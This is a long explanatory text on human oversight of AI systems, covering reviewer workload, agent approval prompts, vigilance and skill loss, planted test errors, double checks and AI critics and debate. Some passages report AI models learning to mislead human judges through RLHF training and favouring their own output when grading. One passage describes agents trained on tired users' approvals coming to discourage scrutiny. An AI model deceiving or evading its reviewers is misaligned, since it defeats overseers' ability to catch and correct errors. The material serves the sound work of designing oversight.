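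The benefits office can set a limit in the same way. At 12 minutes a case, each reviewer can handle 35 a day. The office also has to decide in advance what happens to cases beyond that limit. For a recommendation to stop a payment, the safest rule is to continue the payment until somebody has reviewed the case. The backlog then costs the office money, which gives managers a reason to deal with it. If unreviewed recommendations take effect at the end of the day instead, claimants lose their payments because the office has a backlog.

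A limit matters most when the system fails. Suppose the software flags every case below a set confidence level, and a fault triples the number of flags from 70 to 210. Reviewers would then have 4 minutes per case instead of 12, when they most need the full time. A manager should then stop the AI from issuing that kind of recommendation and find the fault, much as a plant should shut down a unit that its operators can no longer follow.

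### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents also send users large numbers of requests. Many agents ask permission before they edit a file, run a command or send a message, so a single task can lead to dozens of requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 93% of these requests. Like the Polish clerks' low override rate, this figure alone does not show whether people read what they approve. It does mean that a user who reads each request carefully will nearly always find no reason to refuse it.

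Many users stop reading an AI agent's approval requests one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked.

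*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of programming agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did little monitoring while the agent worked, and most never followed its reasoning. They put their effort into agreeing a plan beforehand, dividing the job into small tasks and reviewing the results. To save time, they often treated the plan as a description of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language. One developer, working on software that other teams depended on, said he read and approved every line.

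Every shortcut in review can fail, because an agent may depart from its plan and tests miss whatever nobody thought to test. But in *The Oversight Fallacy*, an account of agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh accept that reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's practical value. They also warn that an approval prompt is oversight in name only if the user can't see enough to judge the request.

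Suppose an agent in the invented office takes 60 steps to reassess 50 households after a rent increase, and a reviewer has 20 minutes to oversee it. If the agent asks for approval at every step, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each. If it asks only three times, for the plan, the new payments and the letters, the reviewer has almost seven minutes each time and can also see how the steps fit together. For example, a request to open a rent table looks harmless by itself, and the reviewer can tell only from the plan that it is last year's table.

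People may not read larger approvals. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, preferred to review AI contributions in small pieces, but when time ran short they accepted bigger ones with less scrutiny. This suggests keeping the pieces of work small while asking for permission less often. The developers in the interviews tried to make each task small enough to test by itself, which is a more useful unit than a single command.

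Some steps need no approval if the agent cannot do damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining the agent to certain files and network connections cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The office could let its agent read files and draft letters freely, but block it from changing a payment without approval. Steps that nobody can undo deserve a separate decision, even if there are few approvals elsewhere. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a team that could not keep up with its AI tools and turned them off while designing its experiment, because it could not have repaired a mistake there.

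The approval screen should list the old and new payments for each of the 50 households and let the reviewer hold back one household's payment while approving the others. If the only choice is to accept or reject all 50, a reviewer who doubts one figure has to delay 49 correct payments to query it. When the agent corrects that figure, the screen should show everything that changed since the last review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread the whole output after each correction because the agent might have changed something else.

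## Keep reviewers alert and skilled when errors are rare

A reviewer with 12 minutes for every case can still miss errors because they are so rare. If the AI in the invented benefits office is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who handles 35 cases a day sees a wrong recommendation about once every three working days. Staying alert for something that rare is hard. A reviewer who spends months agreeing with correct recommendations also gets little practice at working out cases alone.

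### Why people miss rare errors

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Norman Mackworth tried in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one every second. About 12 times in half an hour it jumped twice as far, and participants had to press a key when they saw this. After the first half-hour, the share of double jumps they caught fell by about 10 percentage points, and it fell a little further over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A telephone call partway through improved performance for a while, so the participants could evidently still see the jumps but had stopped attending to them.

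People also miss rare things when they have only just started looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show this prevalence effect too. Mackworth's jumps were brief, but in this kind of search the picture stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. People who rarely find anything tend to move on too early.

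A recent experiment suggests that these searchers were less alert than they seemed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, the researchers could attribute most of the prevalence effect to mind wandering. The evidence is not conclusive, because the participants were at home doing a very dull task and the researchers could not control whose mind wandered. But boredom may explain more of the prevalence effect than earlier researchers assumed.

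The third effect depends on how the machine has performed so far. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This fits the account of automation bias in which people shift their attention to other work.

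### An AI that is right 99% of the time

All three effects can act on the same reviewer. The AI's steady record makes it seem safe to answer emails while reading a file. After two days without finding an error, the reviewer closes each file a little sooner, and by late afternoon their attention wanders. Nobody seems to have measured the three effects together. If Dewis and colleagues are right, the first two overlap, so the three can't simply be added up.

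Suppose together they cut the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 40%. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer with the higher catch rate would introduce as many errors as they fixed by overriding about one in 124 correct recommendations. At the lower catch rate, overriding about one in 248 would be enough. People who expect few errors probably also override fewer correct recommendations, which would offset some of the damage.

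Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. If one in ten of the benefits AI's errors comes from an unread hospital letter, a reviewer will meet that kind of error once in 1,000 cases, or about every six weeks.

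Which of the three effects matters most depends on the job. The prevalence effect is probably the larger problem for someone reviewing benefits files, because each file stays open until the reviewer closes it. Someone watching an AI agent work is more like Mackworth's participants, because a harmful step may be over in seconds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long periods. An operator who has to take over is out of practice, and the situation probably calls for more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

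Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. In her time, former manual operators supervised the automated plants. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her description of the new systems as "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have learned those skills. The same could happen in the benefits office, where today's reviewers may have decided claims by hand for years, but those who join next year will learn the job from the AI's recommendations. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

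A person assigned to monitor an automated system can stop paying attention, with fatal results. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash.

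The investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and they also blamed Uber for having no adequate way to counter complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked how drivers behaved, though they could. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This outcome fits Elish's account of the operator as a crumple zone. The driver still knew how to brake, so the crash is evidence about attention rather than lost skill.

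### Do people lose skills they leave to an AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres had done without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

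With that many patients, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused it. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies after adopting the tool, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark something, which would probably be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. Sánchez treats before-and-after results like this as a reason for further research, not as proof. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for some months, then test all of them without it on the same recordings.

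Doctors detect adenomas in more patients when such a tool is switched on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the tool never failed, patients might gain far more from it than they lost. But doctors need unaided skill when the tool is unavailable, and reviewers need it to judge whether the tool has missed something.

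There is little newer evidence. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and still relied on the Polish study alone for the claim that doctors lose unaided skill. In the 2026 heart-sound experiment, participants' unaided accuracy did not fall while the AI failed, but 40 recordings are far too few to show what happens over months. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2023 case study of an accounting firm whose staff had left part of their work to software. When the firm withdrew the software, the staff found they no longer knew how to do that work. The firm's situation is much like that of a benefits office, but the study covers only one firm.

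### The case that AI agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities needed to oversee it. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts and gets less practice at the task. Someone who uses an agent for a task from the start may never learn to do it themselves.

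They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next version of the agent on these approvals. Tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, so the training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The next version then gives its users even less reason to look closely.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and it groups problems that may have little in common. Fatigue from too many approval requests may be gone after a night's sleep, and automation bias appears within minutes in people who have never used a system before. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is most worrying if the damage lasts, but the evidence for lasting damage is the weakest. That evidence includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, neither of which shows that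 anybody catches fewer errors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user must authorise each step. They agree that better tools would help, but say no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They also argue that expecting well-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' approval could itself favour agents that discourage scrutiny.

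Their claim would look doubtful if people who had overseen agents for a year caught as many errors as similar people who had kept doing the work by hand, or if overseers improved with experience. Anthropic's figures offer some evidence of improvement, since experienced users of its programming agent interrupt it more often than new users, but they don't show whether those users interrupt at the right moments. The feedback loop would break if developers checked approvals against an independent measure of whether the agent had acted correctly, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

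### Breaks, rotation and work without the AI

To keep attention from falling, the EU requires airport security screeners to take a break from inspecting X-ray images after at most 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners perform beyond that limit. In *Session Duration of the X-Ray Screening Task Up for Debate*, Buser and Sterchi (2018) found no difference in performance between screeners who took breaks and those who did not. They also note that even short breaks make people faster, more accurate and less tired in various other attention tasks. An office therefore has good reason to give its reviewers breaks, but no evidence that 20 minutes is the right interval.

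If reviewers rotate between tasks, Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that they should do one task at a time, because people became complacent when they did several at once. A benefits reviewer might read files for an hour with the phone switched off and then spend an hour calling claimants. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with AI review.

Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to maintain their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same proposal and compares it to pilots flying without the autopilot. Some evidence supports the comparison. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised.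 They struggled more with mental work, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

If caseworkers are similar, they will still know how to look up a payslip but may lose the ability to work out which rule applies or what is missing from a file. Practice should therefore concentrate on those two skills. If each case takes half an hour, doing one a day without the AI would take up the time of two or three ordinary reviews. The office could use closed cases with unusual problems, since routine ones give little practice for when the AI fails. Someone should then tell the reviewer whether the answer was right, because Gaube and colleagues name missing feedback as one cause of lost expertise. These measures seem sensible, but no good trial has yet shown that they make people better at catching an AI's errors.

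### False threats in real luggage

Airports have another remedy, which is to make targets less rare. As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff examine the real bag.

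The system also records how many of the fictional threats each screener finds. EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a set level, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Some evidence suggests that the false threats help screeners find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Data on screeners' performance are often secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large or lasting the improvement is.

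Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who searched for letters. In one experiment with 81 people, adding 50 displays that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%. The added targets helped even if nobody pointed them out afterwards, apparently because they made targets seem more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms.

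Screeners' scores on false threats are informative, but they overstate how well screeners detect real ones. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. However, screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than for the false threats.

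### What could go wrong in AI review

The equivalent for AI review is a planted case, which contains a known error and looks like any other case. If each reviewer in the benefits office got one a day in place of a real case, wrong recommendations would make up almost 4% of the reviewer's 35 cases instead of 1%. The planted case would take 12 minutes of the reviewer's day. Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted cases, but the effect on alertness might come sooner. That effect is an inference, because participants in the experiments looked for objects in pictures, not errors in files.

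Reviewers may improve only at finding the kinds of error the office plants. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 160 people searched for a T or an O. When all the added targets were the same letter, people found that letter more often but did no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequent added target. If the office plants only wrong wage figures, its reviewers may study the wages and still overlook a missing hospital letter. The planted cases should include missing documents and any other kind of error found on appeal, although the office can't plant kinds of error that no one has thought of.

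If planted errors look unrealistic, reviewers can learn to recognise them as plants. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images with false threats. About a third looked wrong, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners could start looking for these signs instead of for threats. The benefits office should therefore plant errors that the AI has really made, and change only names and dates in the rest of the file. It should also replace the planted errors regularly. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found more and more of the false threats over four years, possibly because they had come to know the images.

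Feedback can falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns a bag contained no false threat may assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who has just caught a planted error might stop looking for a real one in the same file. Airports make the screener inspect the bag again, and an office that plants an error in a live case should have the reviewer check the file again.

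A planted error in a live case could also harm somebody. A planted X-ray image disappears when the screener presses the button, but a planted recommendation that a reviewer approves could result in a letter telling a woman that her housing payment has stopped. The software has to keep planted recommendations out of the payment system even if the reviewer approves them, and it is safer still to plant the errors in copies of closed cases.

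Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, but warn that any monitoring of reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people will work towards whatever it measures. If pay depends on catching planted errors, reviewers have a reason to override any recommendation that looks planted, even if it is correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

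Reviewing planted cases also takes staff time that could go to other ways of catching rare errors. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people check each image.

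## Add a second check, by a person or by another AI

Breast-screening programmes often have two people examine each image, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. An organisation can similarly add a second checker for AI output, either another person or another AI. How much this helps depends on how strongly the second check tends to fail on the same cases as the first, which is called the dependence between checks.

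In one version of the invented benefits office, 20 of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong and the first reviewer catches half of them. The office hires a second checker who misses only 10% of errors when working alone. If the two checks are independent, the second checker will miss only 1 of the 10 errors that got past the first reviewer. If the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first reviewer, the number will be higher.

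### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear safety analysts estimate this effect with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann set it out in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second action fails if the first has failed.

In the table, p is the second checker's miss rate when working alone, here 10%. The second checker reads the roughly 382 recommendations that the first reviewer accepted and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones, which creates 7.4 new errors a day.

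| Dependence | Chance of missing an error the first reviewer missed | Missed errors left, out of 10 | Wrong decisions left, with false overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 10% | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 = 14.5% | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 = 23% | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 = 55% | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| Complete | 100% | 10 | 17.4 |

Without the second check, the accepted recommendations contain 10 errors. The check barely reduces the total number of errors at moderate dependence and increases it at high dependence. But if a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override, the check is worth having even at high dependence, because the 4.5 errors it catches would do more harm than the 7.4 false overrides it adds.

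Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are versions of a single one:

chance of a second miss = a + (1 − a)p

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. You can read a as the share of cases in which the second check is certain to fail if the first does. In the other cases, the second checker does as well as when working alone.

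Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person who checks their own tax return. Adding up a column of figures again in the same direction has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding it from the bottom up has low dependence, since a badly written 3 can still look like an 8. Redoing the sums a day later without looking at the old ones makes the arithmetic practically independent, but if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way again. A tax firm that works from the customer's records has complete dependence on them, because it can't tell that a believable expense is false. Similarly, a second reviewer who gets only the AI's summary can't tell that it omits a hospital letter.

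### How far to trust the formulas

The values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 rest on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann considered other ways of spacing the levels and dropped those whose results they found unrealistic. They recommended revising the values once there were data, but Yang and Park write that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park have made some first estimates from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 attempts, and both actions failed in only one or two of them, so the range may be largely due to chance. The same student also performed both actions, which is different from one person checking another. The formulas therefore help show how quickly dependence reduces the value of a second check, but an office can't use them to find its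 own level of dependence.

In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers a simpler method derived from THERP, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely than usual to make another error, while one who has misunderstood it is likely to make more errors until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A different crew or a long delay doesn't guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken view.

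By this reasoning, a second clerk will probably catch a first clerk's typing error. The second clerk is much less likely to object to treating a late wage as regular income if everyone in the office has learnt to do so.

However, shared blind spots alone can't make the second checker in the invented office miss more than 20% of the errors that the first reviewer missed. Working alone, the second checker would miss 2 of the day's 20 errors, and at most both would be among the 10 that the first reviewer missed. The higher rates in the table are possible only if the second checker does worse than when working alone, for example by relying on the first reviewer.

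### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shared information that might influence the other.

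The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 36 of these (1%) independently. They did a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none on the other 231. The odds of an error were about the same with a double check as without one (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

This result shows that staff can almost always follow a rule requiring two people to check and still do hardly any independent checks. It doesn't prove that primed checks are useless, because so few doses went without a full check that the interval includes a reduction in the odds of up to 35%. It also doesn't show that independent checks work, because 36 are too few to tell.

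When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and errors were less likely in those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they had a doubt, which gave the second nurse something definite to look for. But more careful nurses may also have asked more often, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

Double checks also take a lot of time, an average of 6.4 minutes each. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If that checking time and those error rates held in the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but hardly for a vitamin tablet. The evidence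 that double checks prevent errors at all is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, and their quality varied considerably.

Simulations suggest how these checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses did their double check, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing it was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

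### People who check after a robot

In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, while others got pictures of boards that a robot had already inspected, with the defects it had found marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the pictures and missed five in the last quarter.

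Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students who followed the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate rose from 16% to 34%. In the THERP formula, this is a degree of dependence of about 21%, between moderate and high. Both groups searched for the same five defects, so the difference can't be due to some defects being harder to see. The robot's work apparently made the students worse at finding what it had missed.

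The students who checked boards after the robot still searched almost the whole surface of each one, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect the students paid less attention. If so, the time a second checker spends on a file is no better evidence of a real check than a log of opened documents.

Cymek and colleagues interpret the result as social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Complacency from watching a reliable machine could equally explain it, or the red marks may have drawn attention away from other parts of the board. A human partner can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who checked chemical products after an almost error-free colleague did fewer checks over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

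### Checkers who could not have done the work

A second checker also needs to understand the work. Ma and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), the experiment with 20 professionals, shows how hard it is to check something one could not have made. The participants, who were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a limitation stated in the instructions.

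When the researchers tried the task beforehand, the agent filled the gap by making up its own definition of a leaver. For example, it might count people with few meetings as leavers, then use the number of meetings to predict who would leave. Such a model looks about 90% accurate, but that figure only measures how well it reproduces the agent's definition, not how well it predicts who will really leave.

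Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four counted as experts based on how they rated their own data-science experience. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were data scientists.

Participants then answered questions about what they had built. Experts earned 51% of the available points on average and novices 22%. Two designers had submitted complete work but could not explain any of it. Three of the eight experts also scored zero. Experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent, and one ran out of time before he could look at the result.

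In another part of the experiment, participants checked a finished analysis without any AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, such as excluding the wrong people. Almost nobody caught mistakes that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. One passage explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were practically zero, and all 20 participants missed the mistake.

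All 20 people worked for one company and had little time, but the last result still matters for a second check, because the office needs the second checker to compare claims with evidence. A second clerk should therefore get a specific instruction, such as "check that the wage in the recommendation matches the payslip". For work that nobody in the office understands, such as a statistical model, the office needs an outside specialist, even if it can afford only a few checks.

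### AI critics and AI debate

AI might help people check work that is too difficult for them to check alone. An AI critic looks for faults in another model's output and describes them to a person, who then decides whether they are real. This can be much easier than finding them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) tested the idea on computer code. The critic caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

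Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped lying would lose, because the opponent could point out the lie. In the invented case of the man who missed two appointments, one copy would argue for stopping his payment and the other for continuing it. The second would have a reason to search the file for an excuse and quote the hospital letter, and the reviewer would only have to read it. If the letter never reached the office, both copies would argue from the same incomplete file.

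The best early evidence for debate came from human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they had not read. Judges who heard two opposing debaters were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* points out that a real AI usually argues for the answer it considers correct, and is usually right. The paper reported no known published test, with human judges and a leading model, in which debate or a similar method beat such an adviser.

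In their own preliminary test of a very short form of debate, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read an AI-written argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the AI alone. Reading both sides may have stopped people from making the AI's answers worse, but it did not help them do better than the AI.

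### Judges who already know the AI's answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people much more time. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first estimated the probability of each of two answers. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

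GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. People answered 74% correctly without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on the AI's accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, people were more confident in its answer after their research than before. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and took this as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a lay person find the right answer.

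*Confirmation bias* also offers an explanation for a 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who talked to an AI answered hard questions better than either the people or the AI did alone. The paper reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they did not discuss the question with the AI at all. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the AI's answer for the rest. That is a sensible way to take a test, but it doesn't let people catch the AI's errors on anything they don't already know.

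Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts in AI-written answers. The help made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when they saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This may explain why doing research helped the freelancers so little, since they already knew the AI's answer before they looked for evidence. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, an office that uses an AI critic could easily have it show the payslip first and its opinion only on request.

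### Is an AI checker independent?

The simplest AI check is to ask the model to look over its own work. Two participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment did something like this. One had several agents criticise each other, and the other asked the agent whether the work met all the requirements. Both submitted complete work, but neither check caught the circular definition of a leaver.

A model from another company may do better, but it can miss the same problems. The participants' agent ran on an Anthropic model, and the researchers used an OpenAI model to help grade the results. Two experts then checked its 160 scores and corrected 15. Most of the corrections were to scores for model validity. The AI grader sometimes overlooked the same circular definition that participants had missed, although its instructions told it to look for such problems. The grader was useful overall, but validity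 was its weakest area, as it was for the participants.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found this kind of overlap on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An office that treats agreement between two AIs as two pieces of evidence may therefore be double counting.

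AI checkers can also be biased towards AI work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested recent models on tasks from Epoch AI staff's own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. If an AI checker in the benefits office has the same preference, it may approve wrong recommendations and object when a reviewer has rightly changed one. The office can test for this by giving the checker pairs of decisions on closed cases, one by the AI and a better one by a caseworker, without saying which is which.

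Training can make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, a standard method at the time. The people judging the answers had 3 to 10 minutes for each. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for computer programs. The training had rewarded whatever convinced the judges. These models are now old, but the same could happen with an AI checker. If a supplier trains its model to satisfy a particular checker, the remaining errors will tend to be those the checker can't detect. The office should ask its supplier whether it trained the model this way, and keep a checker that played no part in the training.

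### Make the second check different from the first

The office can estimate the dependence between its own checks from closed cases with known errors. Suppose the first reviewer missed 40 errors in such cases. A second checker who normally misses 10% should miss about 4 of them if the checks are independent, but in fact misses 16. Yang and Park's formula then gives

a = (16 − 4)/(40 − 4) = 1/3

which is between moderate and high. The office can repeat the test with a different second checker, or with the same one working from different documents, and keep whichever arrangement gives the fewest joint misses.

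To avoid priming, the software should hide the first reviewer's decision and notes until the second checker has recorded an answer. It should also give the second checker some evidence that the first reviewer did not use. In the case of the missing hospital letter, another clerk with the same summary would add nothing, but a colleague who phones the man could settle the matter in a few minutes. Ordinary software can check the sums and dates in the recommendation against the documents. It will make mistakes too, but probably different ones from a language model or a tired clerk.

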